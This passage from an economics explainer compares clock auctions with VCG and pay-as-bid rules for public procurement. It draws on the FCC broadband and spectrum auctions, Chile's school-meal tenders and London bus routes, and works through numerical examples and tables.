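The clock price was a percentage of a ceiling subsidy that the FCC set for each area. In each round, companies named the areas they would serve at the current percentage. The percentage kept falling until the total subsidy fitted the budget. An area with a single bidder then went to that bidder, while bidding in contested areas continued until one company remained.

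The scoring handicapped slower service. In the 2020 auction, when the clock stood at 90%, a company promising gigabit speeds could receive 90% of the ceiling, while one promising 25 megabits per second could receive only 40%.

Both large auctions did well on price. In 2018, 103 bidders won \$1.49 billion over ten years to serve about 713,000 homes and businesses, against ceilings of \$5 billion. In 2020, 180 bidders won \$9.2 billion to serve 5.2 million locations, against ceilings of \$26 billion and a budget of \$16 billion.

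Many of the 2020 promises then fell through. In August 2022 the FCC rejected the final applications of LTD Broadband, which had won \$1.3 billion, and SpaceX's Starlink, which had won \$886 million. Together they accounted for almost a quarter of the total. The FCC concluded that neither had shown it could deliver the service it had promised. LTD had been a fairly small wireless provider before the auction. In 2021 the FCC had also written to 197 winners about areas that seemed to have service already or to contain places such as parking lots and airports.

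Most of this happened because of poor screening. Companies gave only basic information before the auction, and the FCC examined the winners' detailed technical and financial plans afterwards. VCG would have chosen the same companies if they had made the same bids, since it also buys from whoever claims the lowest cost. The parking lots were included because of faulty maps, which would cause the same problem in any auction.

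Weak penalties for default make the problem worse in either format. Suppose a company doesn't know whether serving an area will cost 60 or 140, each equally likely. If it has to deliver, it needs a subsidy of at least 100. If it can walk away for a penalty of 10, it will accept any subsidy above 70, because it plans to build only if the cost turns out to be 60. It therefore underbids a reliable company with a known cost of 90, and half the time nobody builds. Its bid counts as truthful in the theorems, but they assume that a winner always delivers.

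The handicaps created a weakness, because the proof that honest bidding is obviously dominant covers a seller's cost but assumes that the quality of what it sells is known. The television scores used public data, but the broadband scores depended on speeds that bidders promised. A company gained 50 points by promising gigabit service instead of 25 megabits, and the FCC tested the promise only after the company's rivals had left the auction.

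The clock format did contribute one difficulty, because neighbouring areas are often complements for a company building a network. If serving one area costs 80 and serving two costs 100, a company that accepts 60 for each will lose 20 if it wins only one. The FCC reduced this risk by allowing bids on packages of areas, which made the auction more complicated.

When a winner defaulted, its rivals had already dropped out, but the auction had recorded the prices at which they left. The FCC could have written rules that offered the area to the last company to leave. Instead, its rules made those areas available to other subsidy programmes, and their residents had to wait.

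## When is a clock auction the better choice?

In the New York simulations, the clock auction lost about 5% more value than VCG and paid sellers about 24% less. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much a dollar of the buyer's money matters compared with a dollar of lost value. A payment only moves money from taxpayers to sellers, but the taxes behind it discourage some work and trade. Economists often write λ for this extra cost per dollar raised. The total social cost of a public purchase is then

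$$\text{value loss} + \lambda \times \text{payments}.$$

### The break-even point

Let $L$ be VCG's value loss and $P$ its payments. VCG's total is $L + \lambda P$, and with the simulated averages the clock auction's is $1.05L + 0.76\lambda P$. The clock auction is cheaper when $0.24\lambda P$ exceeds $0.05L$, or

$$\lambda > 0.21 \times \frac{L}{P}.$$

Suppose VCG pays $200 million for items worth $100 million to their owners. The break-even λ is then about 0.10. The table shows the totals for one λ below that point and one above it, then repeats the calculation for a clock auction that pays 10% more than VCG, which was the rough estimate for a clock auction that makes every station the same offer.

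| Auction | Value loss | Payments | Total if λ = 0.05 | Total if λ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCG | 100 | 200 | 110 | 160 |
| Clock, paying 24% less | 105 | 152 | 112.6 | 150.6 |
| Clock, paying 10% more | 105 | 220 | 116 | 171 |

The clock auction in the last row does worse on both measures, whatever the value of λ. A buyer would choose it only if it couldn't compute VCG or needed an auction that inexperienced sellers could understand and trust.

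A single purchase can differ greatly from the average. Combining the largest extra loss (10%) with the smallest saving (14%) from Milgrom and Segal's five simulations raises the break-even λ in the example from 0.10 to 0.36.

The savings from a clock auction are also limited, because sellers never accept less than their values and its payments are therefore at least as large as its value loss. A clock auction can lose 5% more value than VCG and pay 24% less only if $0.76P$ is at least $1.05L$, so $L/P$ is at most 0.72 and the break-even λ is at most 0.15. No clock auction can save 24% if VCG already pays sellers little more than their values.

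Lower payments make it easier to cover the cost of a larger purchase, a benefit the formula leaves out but one that mattered to the FCC. The formula also doesn't apply to a private company that ignores its suppliers' profits. Such a buyer prefers the auction with the lower payments.

### Purchases small enough to optimise exactly

VCG took about three months of processor time per auction on the New York map, but many real procurement problems are much easier to solve. The best-documented example is Chile's school meals. The government agency JUNAEB divides the country into about 90 districts and each year awards three-year catering contracts for a third of them. Caterers submit sealed bids for packages of one to eight districts, because serving several districts lets them buy in bulk and share transport. JUNAEB accepts or rejects each bid whole, and pays winners what they bid.

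*A Combinational Auction Improves School Meals in Chile* (Epstein, Henríquez and colleagues, 2002) describes the integer program that picks the winners. It has a yes-or-no variable for each bid and a few more for limits on the number of firms. In 2000 it had 12,100 variables, about five times as many as the VCG program for 218 stations around New York. Yet a commercial solver on a Pentium III computer took only three minutes on average, and almost an hour for the hardest cases.

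The number of bids is a poor predictor of how hard an auction problem is to solve. Only about 30 districts needed a caterer, so the best solution accepted around 15 bids or fewer. The New York program, by contrast, involved finding channels for many stations at once, under nearly 79,000 constraints.

JUNAEB's team solved 704 versions of the problem, varying food quality, expected demand and supplier rules. With nine winning firms in 1999, VCG would have required ten optimisations, one for the allocation and one for each winner's price, which would take half an hour at three minutes each. *Solving multiple scenarios in a combinatorial auction* (2008) shows, with real data from the 2006 auction, that the solver can be significantly faster if it solves the versions in a suitable order and starts each from the solution to another. The same method would suit VCG's pricing problems, which differ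 only in which winner is excluded.

In *Design and Evaluation of Procurement Combinatorial Auctions*, Sang Won Kim (2014) estimated whether VCG would have cost Chile more than paying winners their bids. (This is not the Kim who proved the guarantees for clock auctions described earlier.) He inferred the caterers' costs from their bids, assuming that each firm chose its markups to maximise its expected profit, and then calculated what VCG would have paid. The figures are in millions of dollars a year.

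| Auction year | Rule | Winners' costs | Payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | Pay-as-bid (actual) | 67.2 | 70.5 |
| 2003 | VCG (estimated) | 66.2 | 70.3 |
| 2005 | Pay-as-bid (actual) | 51.5 | 53.4 |
| 2005 | VCG (estimated) | 50.7 | 53.5 |

VCG does better on both measures in 2003. In 2005 its payments are about 0.1 million higher but its costs are 0.8 million lower, so pay-as-bid has the lower social cost only if λ is around 7 or more.

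Nobody has estimated what a clock auction would have done here, but it would have had little room to improve on VCG. If a clock auction in 2003 had chosen caterers whose costs were 5% higher, it would have had to pay them at least 69.5 million to cover those costs. It would have saved at most 0.8 million in payments while adding 3.3 million in costs, which is worthwhile only if λ is above 4.

These results are surprising because complements make VCG expensive in theory, and districts are complements for a caterer. Kim estimates that serving several together cuts costs by up to about 5%. He attributes the low payments to competition, since most firms bid on every district and submitted many packages. In an example based on his, one firm can do job A for 15, another can do job B for 15, and a third will only do both, for 40. VCG pays the first two firms 25 each. If a fourth firm would do either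 job for 17, VCG pays the first two 17 each, and the total falls from 50 to 34.

Kim's estimates depend on his model of how firms bid. He also had to extrapolate the costs of packages that a firm hadn't bid on. If firms in a real VCG auction bid on fewer packages than he assumed, the buyer would have worse alternatives to each winner and would probably pay more.

London's bus route auctions were even smaller. Cantillon and Pesendorfer (2004), in *Auctioning Bus Routes*, studied 179 auctions held between December 1995 and May 2001. The average auction covered 3.77 routes and attracted 4.28 bidders, and the largest covered 21 routes. Operators could bid on packages, and winners were paid what they bid. With so few routes, finding the cheapest combination of bids is easy.

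Companies have also solved large purchases this way. Palacios-Huerta, Parkes and Steinberg (2024), in *Combinatorial Auctions in Practice*, list the following examples:

- Sears bought trucking services on about 1,300 routes over six auctions between 1993 and 1996, and reported saving \$85 million on a \$587 million spend.
- Motorola reported saving \$600 million on materials and air transport worth \$16 billion.
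- One software company, CombineNet, had handled \$35 billion of purchases by 2006, in auctions worth between \$2 million and \$1.6 billion, with reported savings averaging 11.1%.

The savings are measured against what the companies had paid before, so they don't show how VCG or a clock auction would have performed. Nearly all the procurement auctions on the list used integer programming to pick the winners, and all of them paid winners their bids.

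Computing time therefore can't be the main reason these buyers avoided VCG. Kim lists other weaknesses of VCG, including high payments when sellers are complements and vulnerability to bidders who use several names. Suppose a rival offers to do two jobs for 10, and doing both would cost another firm 12. The firm loses the auction if it bids honestly. If it enters as two separate firms that bid 1 for one job each, VCG pays each of them 10 − 1 = 9, so the firm receives 18 and makes a profit of 6.

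The FCC did use VCG in one part of the incentive auction, to assign specific blocks of spectrum to carriers that had already won a number of blocks. Maniyar (2026), in *Fair Combinatorial Auctions*, reports the result for an area covering DeKalb, Illinois, and Kenosha, Wisconsin. T-Mobile and U.S. Cellular bid \$12.2 million in total for the blocks they received and paid nothing, even though Dish had bid about \$237,000 for a block that went to U.S. Cellular. As in the earlier example of a sale, neither T-Mobile's nor U.S. Cellular's presence alone made the other bidders worse off, so VCG charged them nothing. The assignment produced no revenue in three areas.

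### Alternatives to both auctions

With a core-selecting rule, the buyer can find the cheapest set exactly and then reduce the VCG payments until no rejected seller could offer a better deal. With three stations worth 3 (North), 10 (Centre) and 3 (South), VCG pays North and South 7 each. Since the buyer could have bought Centre instead for 10, the core-selecting rule pays them no more than 10 in total, or 5 each.

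This removes the incentive to bid truthfully. If North bids 5 instead of 3, the VCG payments become 7 for North and 5 for South, and the usual rule picks the acceptable payments closest to those, 6 and 4. North gains 1 by overstating its cost. If both owners overstate their costs too much, the buyer takes Centre instead, which wastes value.

Better payment rules reduce the problem but don't remove it. *Designing Core-Selecting Payment Rules* compares 366 payment rules for sales by computing how bidders would behave in equilibrium under each. Seven beat the usual rule on efficiency, revenue and incentives in all 29 variations of a small auction with two items and three bidders. The best rules tend to give better incentives to bidders with large values. However, every core-selecting rule requires finding the optimal allocation for the bids received, so none would have helped the FCC with its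 computing problem.

**Greedy acceptance with threshold prices.** The buyer can accept the best bids until it has what it needs, and pay each winner its threshold price. *Virtualization of 5G Cellular Networks as a Hierarchical Combinatorial Auction* (2015) uses a version of this to sell network capacity, in which each winner's payment depends on the highest bid it blocks. The method needs little computation and makes honest bidding a dominant strategy, but it lacks the clock auction's obvious dominance and protection against coalitions.

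In a purchase, greedy acceptance can also buy from sellers it turns out not to need. Suppose North is worth 11, Centre 10 and South 1. The buyer accepts South first because it is cheapest, but North and Centre still interfere, so it accepts Centre too, which makes South unnecessary. The buyer pays 21, because South would have won with any bid up to 10 and Centre with any bid up to 11. VCG would buy only Centre, for 12, and a clock auction with equal scores would buy it for 11. A clock auction with a perfect checker never buys from a seller it could still release at the end.

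The sealed-bid method described earlier that subtracts bids from interfering pairs has a much better guarantee, but it gives up the winners' privacy.

**Pay-as-bid with a good solver.** Approximate optimisation does much less damage when the buyer pays winners their bids. At the same bids, an allocation 1% above the cheapest costs the buyer 1% more, whereas VCG turns a small error in a total into a large error in a price. The buyer can also change its preferences after seeing the bids. In 1999, JUNAEB chose to pay 4% more for caterers whose performance ratings were 40% higher on average. In a clock auction, it would have had to build that preference into the scores beforehand.

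The buyer gives up honest bidding, and therefore any guarantee of efficiency. Firms have to guess how much to add to their costs, and package bids create a further distortion. In an example adapted from Cantillon and Pesendorfer, a bus company can run each of two routes at a cost of 5. Each route has one rival. One rival will bid 7 and the other 15, but the company doesn't know which. If it bids just under 15 on each route, it wins one and makes nearly 10. If it bids just under 22 for the pair and asks for 15 or more on each route alone, it wins both and makes nearly 12. The company offers a discount on the pair even though running both routes together saves it nothing.

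Such discounts can keep a route from going to the operator that could run it most cheaply. The harm seems to have been small in Chile, where firms had many competitors and Kim estimates the excess cost at about 1.5%. In theory, the harm can be far greater, as the earlier example of first-price procurement showed.

**Best and final offers.** In the earlier clock auction, the stations' values were 6 for North, 10 for Centre and 1 for South, and Centre had a score of 2. North's exit at 6 forced the buyer to take Centre. The design in *Procurement Auctions with Best and Final Offers* would let North freeze its price at 6 and stay in the auction. South's price can then fall until the pair is cheaper than Centre, so the buyer takes North and South, which have the lower total value.

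The paper proves that the outcome is efficient in every subgame perfect equilibrium, where every seller makes the best available choice at each point of the auction, whatever has happened before. This holds however complicated the buyer's needs are. But it assumes that sellers know one another's costs, and honest bidding is no longer a dominant strategy. The buyer must also recompute its preferred set of sellers as prices change, which means solving an optimisation problem rather than just checking feasibility.

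The payments are also hard to predict, because a lower starting price can raise the total. Suppose ten sellers have no costs. The buyer gains 1 from each of the first eight it buys from, nothing from the ninth and 1 from the tenth. Dropping any two sellers loses it only 1, so it won't pay any pair more than 1 in total. If prices start at 1, the price of the first seller asked freezes there, the others fall to 0, and the buyer pays 1 in total. If prices start at 0.5, every price freezes immediately and the buyer pays 5.

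### Which conditions favour which auction

The table shows how the features of a purchase affect the choice. "Sealed bids" means a sealed-bid auction that chooses winners by exact optimisation and uses either VCG or pay-as-bid prices.

| Condition | Which way it points | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Problem size | Sealed bids if a solver finishes within the deadline, a clock if it doesn't | Practice: minutes in Chile. Simulation: no national VCG allocation after several days |
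| Number of winners | Many winners favour a clock over VCG | Arithmetic: 10 optimisations for Chile in 1999, 176 for the FCC, with pricing errors that add up |
| Complementarity | Unclear, because it raises VCG's payments and the clock's value loss | Theorems for both effects. Sang Won Kim's estimates show that competition can keep VCG's payments low |
| Thin competition | Against both, unless the buyer can set a good ceiling price | Practice: the FCC owed over \$50 billion after one round at a high target |
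| Several items per owner | Sealed bids on packages | Simulation: withholding raised clock payments by 13.5% at the final target and 42.4% at the first |
| Fixed budget | A clock | Theorem: Milgrom and Segal's extension keeps honest bidding obviously dominant. VCG with a budget isn't truthful |
| Bidder sophistication | A clock for inexperienced sellers, sealed package bids for specialists | Laboratory experiments for the first. Practice for the second: Chilean caterers averaged about 2,000 bids each in 2003 |

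The first row usually matters most, because a buyer can't use VCG or core-selecting payments if the solver can't finish. The buyer can test this beforehand by making up plausible bids at the expected scale and timing the solver on both the allocation and pricing problems. If these take too long to solve, pay-as-bid is still possible, but only with sellers who can bid competently under it. The FCC had many winners, a budget and hundreds of small owners, all of which favoured a clock auction, while the main argument against one was the presence of large station groups.

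Complementarity, the unclear row, can determine which auction is better when the problem is easy to solve. For example, a highway agency might have two possible routes, each with ten plots, and need every plot on one of them. Each plot on the second route is worth 11 to its owner, for a total of 110. The table compares VCG with a clock auction that makes every owner the same offer, for three sets of values on the first route.

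| Values on the first route | VCG's value loss | VCG pays | Clock's value loss | Clock pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten plots at 10 (total 100) | 100 | 200 | 100 | 110 |
| One plot at 20, nine at 8 (total 92) | 92 | 272 | 110 | 200 |
| One plot at 20, nine worth 89 together (total 109) | 109 | 119 | 110 | 200 |

VCG's payments depend on the gap in total value between the two routes. The clock auction's payments depend on the most valuable single plot, because its owner exits first and sets the price for everyone on the other route. In the first row, the clock auction does as well on value and costs much less. In the second, it chooses the wrong route and loses an extra 18 in value but saves 72 in payments, so it is better if λ is above 0.25. In the third, it is worse on both value and payments. An agency that expects similar plots on routes of clearly different total value should therefore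 lean towards the clock auction, and one that expects a few very valuable plots on closely matched routes should lean towards VCG.
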